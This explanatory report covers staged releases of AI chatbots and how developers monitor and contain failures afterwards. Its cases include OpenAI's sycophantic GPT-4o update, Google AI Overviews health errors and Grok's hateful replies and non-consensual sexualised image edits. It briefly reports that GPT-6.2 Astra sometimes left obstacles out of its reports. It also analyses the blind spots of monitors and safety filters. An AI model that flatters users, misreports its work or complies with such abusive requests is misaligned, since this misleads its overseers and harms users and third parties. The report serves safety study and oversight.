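In a staged release, a developer gives a few people access to a new model, looks at what happens, and then decides whether to expand access, stop or roll back. This limits how many people encounter failures that the developer's tests missed.

### The usual stages

Companies name and order the steps differently, but an update to a public chatbot typically goes through some version of these:

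| Who gets access | What the developer decides next |
|---|---|
| Staff, who use the model in their own work | Whether it is good enough to show outsiders |
| Invited testers, including hired experts | Which faults to fix before the public meets them |
| A small random share of users, perhaps 1% | Whether it does worse than the old version in ordinary use |
| Wider groups, such as 10% and then half | Whether rarer failures appear, and whether monitoring and support staff can cope |
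| Everyone | Whether to keep it or go back |

Staff and invited testers can explain what bothers them about an answer, but they are not typical users. The first results that should hold for everyone come from releasing the new version to a random share of users. This also allows an A/B test, in which the developer compares those users with others who keep the old version over the same days. Most people in an A/B test don't know they are in one, which is a good reason to let willing testers find the worst faults first.

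A developer can also limit a release by capability, type of user or region. Limiting the number of users lowers exposure to every failure and, if they are chosen at random, keeps the sample representative. Limiting capability, for example by releasing a smaller model or leaving out memory, can make failures less severe, but the developer learns nothing about the missing part. Admitting only adults or paying customers may protect the people most at risk, but the developer won't learn how the system behaves with them. Regional limits usually follow laws and languages. A launch in the United States alone won't show whether the chatbot gives the right emergency number in Kenya.

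### GPT-2 and the scale from closed to open

OpenAI set a precedent for staging releases by capability in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce propaganda and spam. It released four versions in order of size, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

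OpenAI worked with four outside research institutions during the release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The small increase between the last two scores made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

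OpenAI would probably have gone ahead with the last release whatever it found. In August, it said that its partners' results or malicious use could change the plan, but it did not say how bad either would have to be. It had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November others had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was continuing so that there would be an example of a complete staged release. The credibility comparison also left out most of the increase, because it compared the largest model only with the August one. The largest model scored 0.19 points above the August model but 0.84 above the May one.

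OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later recast the GPT-2 release as a case of "outsized caution", from a time when the company expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had been OpenAI's head of policy research and took part in the GPT-2 discussions, accused the company of rewriting history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the release "was 100% consistent" with OpenAI's current policy of iterative deployment. He denied that any of the caution came from expecting a sudden leap. He also feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on people with safety concerns, and that without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger the company would "just keep shipping".

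OpenAI's posts from 2019 mostly support Brundage. They describe gradual releases with published findings, and discuss propaganda, spam and bias without mentioning a sudden leap. But one motive was probably to practice for human-level AI. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that developers who succeeded in building it would need "historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research. The lack of misuse also doesn't prove that the caution was excessive, since the delay may have helped prevent misuse.

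Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places releases on a scale with six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases it in steps over a planned period.
3. Hosted: people use it through the developer's own website or app, as with ChatGPT.
4. Cloud or API: other companies' software can send it requests, and the developer can track and limit them.
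5. Downloadable: people can run the model on their own machines, but the developer withholds some components, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: everything is available, including the training data.

Releasing a system more openly helps outside researchers audit it but makes misuse harder to control, and it can be irreversible. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

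Staged release fits awkwardly as the scale's second level, because it is a way of moving between levels. GPT-2 began as a staged release and is now downloadable. The scale also describes what people can do with a system, not how many people use it. A chatbot with 1,000 users and one with a billion are both classed as hosted, though a fault in the second could hurt a million times as many people.

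### ChatGPT Health's limited start

The first release of ChatGPT Health combined all four kinds of limit. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) invited people to join a waitlist on January 7 and promised access to "a small group of early users". The release excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI had yet to settle regulatory questions there. Only Americans could connect their medical records. OpenAI planned to open the feature to all users on the web and on Apple devices "in the coming weeks".

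The wider launch came 28 weeks later, on July 23, and was limited to adults in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of health conversations among people with access had taken place outside the separate health section. OpenAI therefore let ChatGPT use connected health information in any conversation, with the user's permission.

This was a useful discovery about the design, but OpenAI published no failure rate from those 28 weeks. It said doctors had tested the new version extensively, but gave no results. The best public evidence of the first version's failures came from the triage test by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The waitlist mainly limited the new risks of connecting medical records. It did little to limit exposure to bad medical advice, because people could already ask ordinary ChatGPT about their health.

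### What a small first stage can detect

A stage can be large enough for a new version to harm people but too small for the developer to detect the harm. Suppose the first stage has one million randomly chosen users, and a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users of the old version. The developer should expect 10 cases if the new version has the same rate and 20 if it doubles the rate. If the rate is unchanged, chance produces 20 or more cases in only about 1 in 300 such stages, so 20 cases would be a good reason to stop.

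But most people who are harmed will never tell the developer. If monitoring finds a fifth of the cases, the developer will see 2 on average at the old rate and 4 at the new one. When the average is 2, chance alone produces 4 or more about one time in seven, so the developer could easily dismiss the increase as bad luck.

To compare stages of different sizes, suppose the developer sets an alarm at a number of cases that chance would reach no more than about 5% of the time if the rate had not changed:

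| Users in the stage | Share of cases found | Found at the old rate | Found at double the rate | Alarm set at | Chance of catching the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | All | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| 1 million | All | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% |
| 1 million | A fifth | 2 | 4 | 5 | 37% |
| 5 million | A fifth | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% |

Monitoring that detects a fifth of cases therefore needs five times as many users to be equally informative. If the developer missed the doubling and released the new version to 1.2 billion people, there would be 12,000 extra cases over the same period.

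For ChatGPT, even a 1% stage would include 12 million people. Monitoring that caught a fifth of cases would detect about 24 at the old rate and 48 at the new one, a clear difference. A company with only a million users would have to detect a larger share of cases or run the stage for longer.

These figures assume that the developer already knows the old rate. If it can only compare against a control group of another million people, a split at least as lopsided as 20 cases to 10 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. A larger control group is easy to get, because it can include everyone who still has the old version. But the developer must look equally hard for harm in both groups, because closer attention to the new version would make it seem more dangerous than it is.

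### Stopping rules

In a stopping rule, the developer specifies which harm it will count, how many cases will halt the release and who will halt it. The developer should write the rule before the stage begins, because people who have spent months on a model can usually find a reason not to count the case that would halt its release.

Checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If the old and new versions are equally safe, a developer who compares them once at the usual 5% significance threshold has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. Comparing them at ten evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant difference raises that chance to about 19%. With twenty checks, it is about 25%.

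The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of checks, so each of ten checks would use a threshold of 0.5%. This is stricter than necessary, because each check includes all the data from the ones before it. Pocock's method, developed for clinical trials, allows for this overlap and sets the threshold for ten checks at about 1.1%. Other methods require very strong evidence at the early checks and use a threshold close to the usual 5% at the last one.

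Some stopping rules need no correction for repeated checks. If the developer's rule is to stop at 16 cases over the whole stage, it can check the total every hour, because a running total never falls and so reaches 16 during the stage only if the final count is at least 16. If the harm has become three times as common, the sixteenth case should arrive about halfway through the stage, and the developer can stop then.

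Checking results repeatedly is more dangerous when the developer is looking for improvement than when it is looking for harm. A team that checks approval ratings every morning and launches on the first significantly favourable day will approve many versions that are no better than the old one. A false alarm about safety may cause only a few weeks' delay, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms for severe harms. A death that may involve the chatbot should prompt an immediate investigation, regardless of the statistics.

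### What short stages miss

A bigger sample doesn't help detect a harm that takes months to develop. If people typically begin to drop their friends after ten weeks of heavy use, a two-week test will miss it, even with 50 million users. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. For some people, the effects lasted weeks or months. One remedy is to keep a random 1% of users on the old version for six months after the launch, if that version is reasonably safe, and compare them with everyone else.

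Short stages can also miss harm that affects few users. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a stage of 10,000 people would include about seven of them. Average scores can hide harm to these users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, gave GPT-5 in ChatGPT a low average score for escalation, 0.28, but the standard deviation between conversations was 0.44, because most went fairly well and a few went much worse.

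OpenAI's first sign of such trouble came in March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so its monitoring missed almost all cases of this kind of harm.

People may also enjoy what harms them, and an A/B test that measures enjoyment will then favour the harmful version. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users so attached to the model that they tried to recreate it. Their attachment doesn't prove that the model had harmed them.

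### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering update to GPT-4o is OpenAI's best-known release failure. OpenAI trains a model's behaviour by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

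Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. It also found that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

OpenAI made many versions of the update and chose a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Results on the standard tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch.

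A version that OpenAI staff called HH won the A/B test. Four employees told The New York Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. However, the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train the model. Good ratings therefore showed that the training had worked, but were poor evidence that the model was good for users.

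Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told The New York Times that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy before the launch. If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its own account suggests. OpenAI does acknowledge that it was wrong to favour the positive A/B test over the testers' unease.

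OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users on Friday. Going from a small test to everyone in about a day left no time to learn from the groups in between. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the update was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, and on Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly, but it was mostly the public that detected the problem, and they could because the flattery was so blatant. An update with subtler flattery might have stayed in place for months.

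Rolling back an update can restore a version that has problems of its own. This may have happened when OpenAI restored a version from late March, which its staff called GG. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and The New York Times reported that these included GG. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

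### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Three days later, it promised to treat faults such as hallucination, deception and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its other tests and A/B experiments. It would check more closely whether models followed its published rules for behaviour, and let volunteers try some models before launch. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

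OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on a site that collects test results, gives GPT-4o a score of 14.5 and two versions of GPT-5 scores of 5.2 and 4, where lower is better. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* shows that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in preliminary A/B tests of the faster GPT-5 version. Only OpenAI could have run those tests on ChatGPT's users, so the results are good evidence that it had added the measure missing in April.

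*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit from outside the company, confirms the improvement. It found that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn and was more likely to flatter than to push back. The audit used difficult conversations, so the rate in ordinary use may differ.

OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour has the strongest support, because the company kept it when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also followed its promise to explain limitations when it disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes left obstacles out of its reports.

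It is harder to tell whether OpenAI announces every subtle change. When the auditors tested GPT-5 through the API in early October 2025, its balance of good and bad behaviour was the reverse of what another team had found in mid-August. GPT-4o's results had stayed roughly the same, so the reversal is more likely to have come from a change in GPT-5 than from a difference in testing. That doesn't prove that OpenAI changed the model without saying so, but customers could have received very different behaviour under the same model name. OpenAI's promise of volunteer testing is even harder to check, because it covers only "some cases". ChatGPT Health's waitlist was a trial of this kind, but of a new feature rather than a change in a model's personality.

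The commercial pressure behind the mistake remains. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to The New York Times. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it tracks whether people return because that shows the product is useful. That is often true, but people who used HH also returned more.

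### What makes a stage a test

A stage tests a model only if some result would stop the release. Otherwise it only slows the launch, which may reduce harm for a few weeks, but everyone will eventually be exposed to the same fault.

For an update like the one to GPT-4o, OpenAI could have given the new version to a random 1% of users, about five million people at the time, and compared them for a month with users who kept the old one. Before starting, it would have had to define the failures that mattered, such as endorsing a delusion or taking both sides in the same quarrel, and decide how large an increase in each would end the trial. Two reported cases could mean two actual failures or two hundred, so OpenAI would also have needed to estimate what share of failures its monitoring could find, for instance by having experts read a random sample of conversations.

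The measures that decide whether a model moves to the next stage should not be the ones used to train it. Thumbs-up ratings could still show whether people liked the update, but graders who had never seen those ratings should judge whether it flattered users. Testers who object to a model's behaviour should be able to hold it at the current stage until somebody has investigated, even if they can't yet quantify the problem.

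Outsiders could help choose the invited testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing their access. Such a board could make sure the testers include people who speak languages other than English, and people with mental illness who have agreed to take part with a clinician's support.

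The developer also needs a version to return to that it has already checked for the same faults. GG had not been checked for them. When the stage ends, the developer should publish how many people took part, how long they used the system, what failures it found and what share of failures it probably missed. If OpenAI had done this for ChatGPT Health, the 28 weeks of limited access could have shown whether the feature was safe enough to release to more people.

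## Monitoring and containing failures after release

Some failures get past every test and release stage and reach the whole public. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) offered an early plan for how developers should handle them, adapted from how companies respond to computer break-ins. They wrote about catastrophes such as an AI model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of their plan also suits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

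From first occurrence to repair, the response to a failure has five steps:

1. Detection: somebody notices a bad answer.
2. Confirmation: the developer checks that the answer is real and finds out how common it is.
3. Containment: the developer limits how many more people it reaches or how badly it hurts them.
4. Correction: the developer fixes the cause and tests the fix.
5. Notice: the developer tells the people who may have relied on the answer.

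O'Brien and colleagues put preparation first, saying the developer should decide in advance who may shut a model down and on what evidence. In one of their invented scenarios, a model begins to misbehave at one in the morning while the chief executive is asleep. The head of the monitoring team shuts it down without waiting for permission, because the company's written plan allows it.

### The exposure formula

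The number of people a failure reaches depends on how long it lasts as well as how often it happens:

people affected = failure rate × users per day × (days to detect + days to contain)

The failure rate here is the share of each day's users who experience the failure. If the same people experience it repeatedly, the formula counts cases instead of people.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000 of them, or 1,000 people. One in 1,000 of those people complains, and the developer investigates after 20 complaints. It then needs five days to contain the failure. The table compares this situation with three improvements:

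| | Cases per day | Days to detect | Days to contain | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 25,000 |
| Half the failure rate | 500 | 40 | 5 | 22,500 |
| Containment in one day | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 21,000 |
| Five times as many cases reported | 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 9,000 |

Halving the failure rate barely reduces the number of people who experience a failure before the developer detects it, because complaints then arrive half as fast and detection takes about twice as long. If the developer needs *k* reports before it acts and hears about a share *s* of cases, about *k*/*s* people experience the failure before it is detected, whatever the failure rate. With *k* = 20 and *s* = 0.001, that is 20,000 people.

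This depends on how the developer finds failures. If the developer had found this one in a scheduled audit on day 20, halving the rate would have halved the total to 12,500. A lower rate is also the only protection against failures that nobody detects.

### What each channel misses

Developers can run automated graders on a sample of real answers. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume of three billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in a million answers would happen 3,000 times a day. If OpenAI graded 100,000 answers each day, the sample would include such a failure only once every ten days on average. If the grader wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, staff would have to review about 1,000 false alarms for each real case.

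People who see too many false alarms stop taking alerts seriously. O'Brien and colleagues call this alert fatigue. They recommend responding to weak evidence with only mild measures, such as filtering some answers, and requiring much stronger evidence for a shutdown. Graders also miss any kind of failure that nobody has described to them, which is how OpenAI's monitoring overlooked users' psychological distress in early 2025.

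Users can report failures that no grader is looking for, but they have no reason to report a false answer they believe. In another part of the sleeping executive scenario, the system automatically cuts off most users once users mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. That rule would catch a model that produces nonsense, but it would probably have missed the flattering GPT-4o update, which users preferred in the A/B test.

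Outside researchers can look for failures that the developer has overlooked or would rather not publicise. However, they can't see the developer's traffic, so they can usually show that a failure happens but not how often. A careful study also takes weeks or months.

Journalists find failures quickly, but they tend to find the ones that make good stories. When Google opened its AI Overviews search summaries to all American users in May 2024, people soon noticed that one summary recommended eating a rock a day. Few people would follow that advice. A summary that gives misleading normal ranges for a liver test is more dangerous, but it looks dull and correct, and most readers would need a specialist to spot the error.

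Public reports also need checking. In *AI Overviews*, a post about the 2024 errors, Google said there were a "very large number" of faked screenshots, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy that Google says its system never gave. Google suggested that people try the searches themselves, but this is a weak test of a system whose answers vary. If a bad answer appears one time in 20, there is a 60% chance that ten attempts will all miss it. The developer's own records of what it showed users are much better evidence.

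Privacy limits what those records can contain. OpenAI's replays of past conversations, for example, left out Temporary Chats. Removing names from the other conversations protects users, but a developer who finds 20 dangerous answers then can't warn the people who received them or ask what happened to them. Users' dependence on the system is the hardest failure to monitor, because detecting it means following one person's conversations for months.

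*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), which presents a design for AI safety controls, proposes a compromise. The developer would keep as little data as possible, encrypt any conversations it needs as evidence, and delete them after a fixed time. A classifier could trigger a safer answer on its own, but a person with separate authority would have to approve any step that affects the user, since a worrying message doesn't prove what its writer intends. This would prevent some wrongful reports to the police or family, but it would also slow help in a real emergency.

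### Standing safeguards

Some safeguards run all the time and can limit harm from a failure that nobody has noticed yet. Filters are the most common. If three filters each miss 10% of dangerous answers, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1%. But filters trained on similar data often have the same blind spots. Let γ be the chance of a condition that could defeat all the filters at once, and let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be their miss rates the rest of the time. Eslamimehr shows that the chance of all three missing is at most

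γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × ε₃

With γ at 2% and a 10% miss rate for each of the three filters, this limit is 2.1%, or 21 times the figure for independent filters. Adding a fourth filter of the same quality would lower it only to 2.01%. A developer would do better to replace one of the three with a filter that works differently.

Each filter also blocks some harmless answers. If each wrongly blocks 1%, three independent filters will together wrongly block almost 3%. Eslamimehr tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 84 cases and found that none gave much harmful help. The models differed mainly in how useful they were on harmless requests and how well they steered people away from unsafe ones. Language models did all the grading, and each tested model had only one attempt per case, so the tests could easily have missed rare failures.

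Routing sends a sensitive conversation to a model that handles it better, as ChatGPT does for users in acute distress. Its value depends heavily on whether the router recognises the conversation. Two versions of GPT-5 handled 27% and 92% of OpenAI's difficult mental health conversations as the company wanted. If a router recognised 80% of such conversations and moved them from the weaker version to the stronger one, failures would fall from 73% to 21%. About 15 of those 21 percentage points would come from conversations the router missed. OpenAI's figures compare the two models and don't measure its actual router. A false alarm can change the chatbot's manner partway through a conversation, for example while someone is using it to write a novel about grief.

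Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a developer can accept many false alarms. Showing it reliably is harder, since ChatGPT Health's crisis banner appeared or disappeared when irrelevant details changed. Developers also can't tell whether anyone called by counting how often a banner appears.

Errors in age estimation have more serious consequences. OpenAI began estimating users' ages in ChatGPT in January 2026 to give teenagers a more restricted version. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 million of them under 18, and its system recognises 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would restrict 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults, and treat 1 million minors as adults. The wrongly flagged adults would have to accept the restrictions or prove their age, perhaps by submitting a photograph or an identity document.

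Even a correct age check fails if the product doesn't enforce the result. While investigating the social network X, Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, found that accounts without a verified adult age could still see some pornography that X had put behind an age gate. X changed its service after Ofcom raised the problem.

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents restrict a teenager's account and receive an alert if the system detects possible self-harm. The controls help only families who set them up, and a teenager can often open another account. A false alert can also reveal something private to a parent who reacts badly.

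Because safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations, a developer can limit sessions by suggesting a break, as ChatGPT does, or by ending the conversation after a fixed number of messages. Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five turns per conversation in February 2023, after long exchanges had produced hostile replies and declarations of love, and began to relax the limit within days. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) warns that safety measures can create risks of their own, and a session limit easily could. If someone mentions a plan for suicide and the conversation then resets, the chatbot may no longer have that information.

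### Emergency measures, from mildest to strongest

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of correction: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, forbidding high-risk uses, and shutting the model down. For a public chatbot or search tool, the usual choices run from a change of wording to full withdrawal:

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
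| Change the system prompt | OpenAI told GPT-4o to flatter less while it prepared a rollback | The tendency remains in the model |
| Switch off a feature or topic | Google removed AI summaries for some questions about liver tests | A reworded question may bring them back |
| Restrict users or regions | xAI limited Grok's image tool on X to paying users | People who keep access can still cause harm |
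| Roll back | OpenAI returned users to an earlier GPT-4o | The earlier version may have the same fault |
| Withdraw | Meta took down Galactica, a science model that made things up | Users and businesses lose the product |

A developer can combine these measures, using a quick one while it prepares a better one. If people are getting hurt and the cause is unknown, it makes sense to start near the bottom of the table and restore access later.

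O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving more people the authority to stop a model, so that somebody acts in time. They cite Toyota, where any worker on a production line can pull a cord to halt it, and Amazon, where customer support staff can take a defective product off sale. A chatbot company could give the same power to the clinicians and testers who read its worst conversations, since they may recognise a danger before it shows up in the statistics.

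### Google's AI Overviews

Before the 2024 launch, Google had expert testers attack AI Overviews, evaluated it on typical queries and tried it on a share of real searches. Google says that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, so a sample of typical queries would not have included the question. One of the few pages about eating rocks was a joke republished on a geological software company's site, and the AI summary repeated it. Another summary presented a forum user's joke about using glue to keep cheese on pizza as a cooking tip.

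Strange answers began to circulate within days of the launch, which Newsday dates to mid-May. Google promised "swift action" about a week before the end of the month, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), and by the end of the month, roughly two weeks after the launch, it had made and announced more than a dozen changes. It limited the use of jokes and forum posts as sources, got better at recognising nonsensical questions, stopped showing summaries for some kinds of query, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions. These corrections were sensible because each covered many possible questions instead of one embarrassing answer.

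Google added that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. This figure offers limited reassurance because the policies cover harmful or obscene content, so an ordinary factual error might not count. It also counts each unique query once, however many people ask it, so multiplying the rate by Google's traffic would not show how many people saw a bad answer.

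The health changes did not prevent a second public failure. On January 2, 2026, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, recorded errors that the Guardian had found in advice about cancer and liver disease. One summary included advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat food, which experts said was the opposite of the right advice. Others gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that these ranges vary with age, sex and other factors, so someone with serious liver disease might believe they were healthy.

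The Guardian reported on January 11 that Google had removed some of the summaries, according to pslhub (2026), a patient safety site. Google therefore took at most nine days to remove them, but the removal was narrow. Mathur (2026) reported in *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* that summaries disappeared for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" but at first still appeared for "LFT reference range", an abbreviated version of the same query. Thubron, in *Google removes AI answers from some medical searches after experts warn*, noted that disputed summaries about cancer and mental health stayed up.

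Google disagreed that all of these were failures. Its clinicians reviewed the examples and concluded that in many cases the information was accurate and came from good websites. The individual numbers in the liver ranges may be accurate, but a summary can still mislead readers if it doesn't explain whom the ranges apply to. Google also said its summaries tell people when to seek expert advice, but Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, accused the company of playing those warnings down.

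Nobody outside Google knows how long the liver summaries had been appearing, which probably matters more than the nine days. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, puts the feature's audience at over 2 billion people a month. If one in 100,000 of them saw a misleading liver summary each month, that would be 20,000 viewings a month and 240,000 a year, with only about 6,000 in the last nine days. Google could have reduced the total far more by having doctors check summaries for common medical tests than by responding faster to the Guardian.

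Google would not comment on individual removals, so people who had already relied on a summary had no obvious way to learn that it had been removed. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but those reports don't reach readers either. Google could show signed-in users a correction the next time they searched for the subject, though some would object to being reminded of their medical searches.

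### Grok's two public failures

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. It answers people in public on X, so one bad reply can reach many readers. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI changed the software that feeds instructions to Grok. By the next morning, Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic replies, sometimes unprompted. xAI noticed that morning and could have switched off the replies at any time. It left the account running until about 3 p.m., 16 hours after the update and at least three hours after noticing the problem.

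To find the cause, xAI removed parts of Grok's instructions and watched how the answers changed. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed instructions not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. Following them in a hateful thread meant writing hateful replies. xAI deleted the old code that had brought these instructions back, published Grok's new system prompt, and apologised three days after the pause.

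The company's explanation may be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found that xAI had already changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). The pause stopped the replies immediately and deleting the faulty lines removed the trigger, but if Musk was right, the underlying tendency was still in the model.

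The other failure was slower and much larger. On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for editing pictures with Grok, and many used it to undress women and children in photographs. The people harmed were mostly not the users. By January 3, Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix, according to Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. The restrictions then arrived in steps:

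| Date in 2026 | Measure | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Only paying users could make images with Grok on X | Paying users could continue, and the separate Grok app stayed open to everyone |
| January 14 | Grok on X would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing | The Grok chatbot still made sexualised images on request |
| By October | British users of the separate chatbot could no longer view, make or share pornography | Users elsewhere were not covered |

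The dates of the January measures come from the Scottish magazine Holyrood. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the gap left by the app, and CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* describes the British restrictions.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help sort a sample of 20,000 Grok images and classed 12,995 as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported that this implied about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days. The category includes pictures that broke no law. At an average of 273,000 a day, about 1.6 million sexualised images would have appeared in the six days between the admission of January 3 and the first restriction. Detection was quick, and most of the avoidable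 exposure came from slow containment.

The January restrictions were only partly effective. Nine Reuters reporters sent Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 two weeks later. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so a much more effective safeguard was already available. Grok's public account did improve, which suggests that X fixed the publicly visible part of the problem.

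Stopping new images also did not remove the ones already posted. Of the 101 sexualised images of children that the campaign group had found in its sample, 29 were still online on January 15. Ofcom opened an investigation that month, and by mid-October it was still deciding whether X had broken the law.

### What developers have adopted since 2023

Developers now have most of the tools that O'Brien and colleagues described. OpenAI and xAI can replace a system prompt within hours, Google can switch off summaries for a single subject, and OpenAI can return hundreds of millions of people to an earlier model in about a day. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published accounts of their failures resemble the reviews that O'Brien and colleagues recommend after an incident. Eslamimehr notes that several developers also committed in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks and report incidents, but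 cautions that publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company follows it.

They seem to have made less progress on deciding in advance when to use the tools. In their accounts of the failures described here, Google, xAI and OpenAI describe noticing bad answers or complaints, not crossing a limit they had set beforehand. X could easily have set a limit for Grok's image tool, such as switching it off if more than one in 1,000 sampled images undressed a real person. The actual share of sexualised images was hundreds of times higher, so a sample of a few hundred images from the first day would have shown the problem.

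### Why a model is hard to withdraw

In 2016, Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that users had taught to post abuse, after 16 hours, and in 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. They worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once people and businesses relied on it, and the case of GPT-4o supports that concern.

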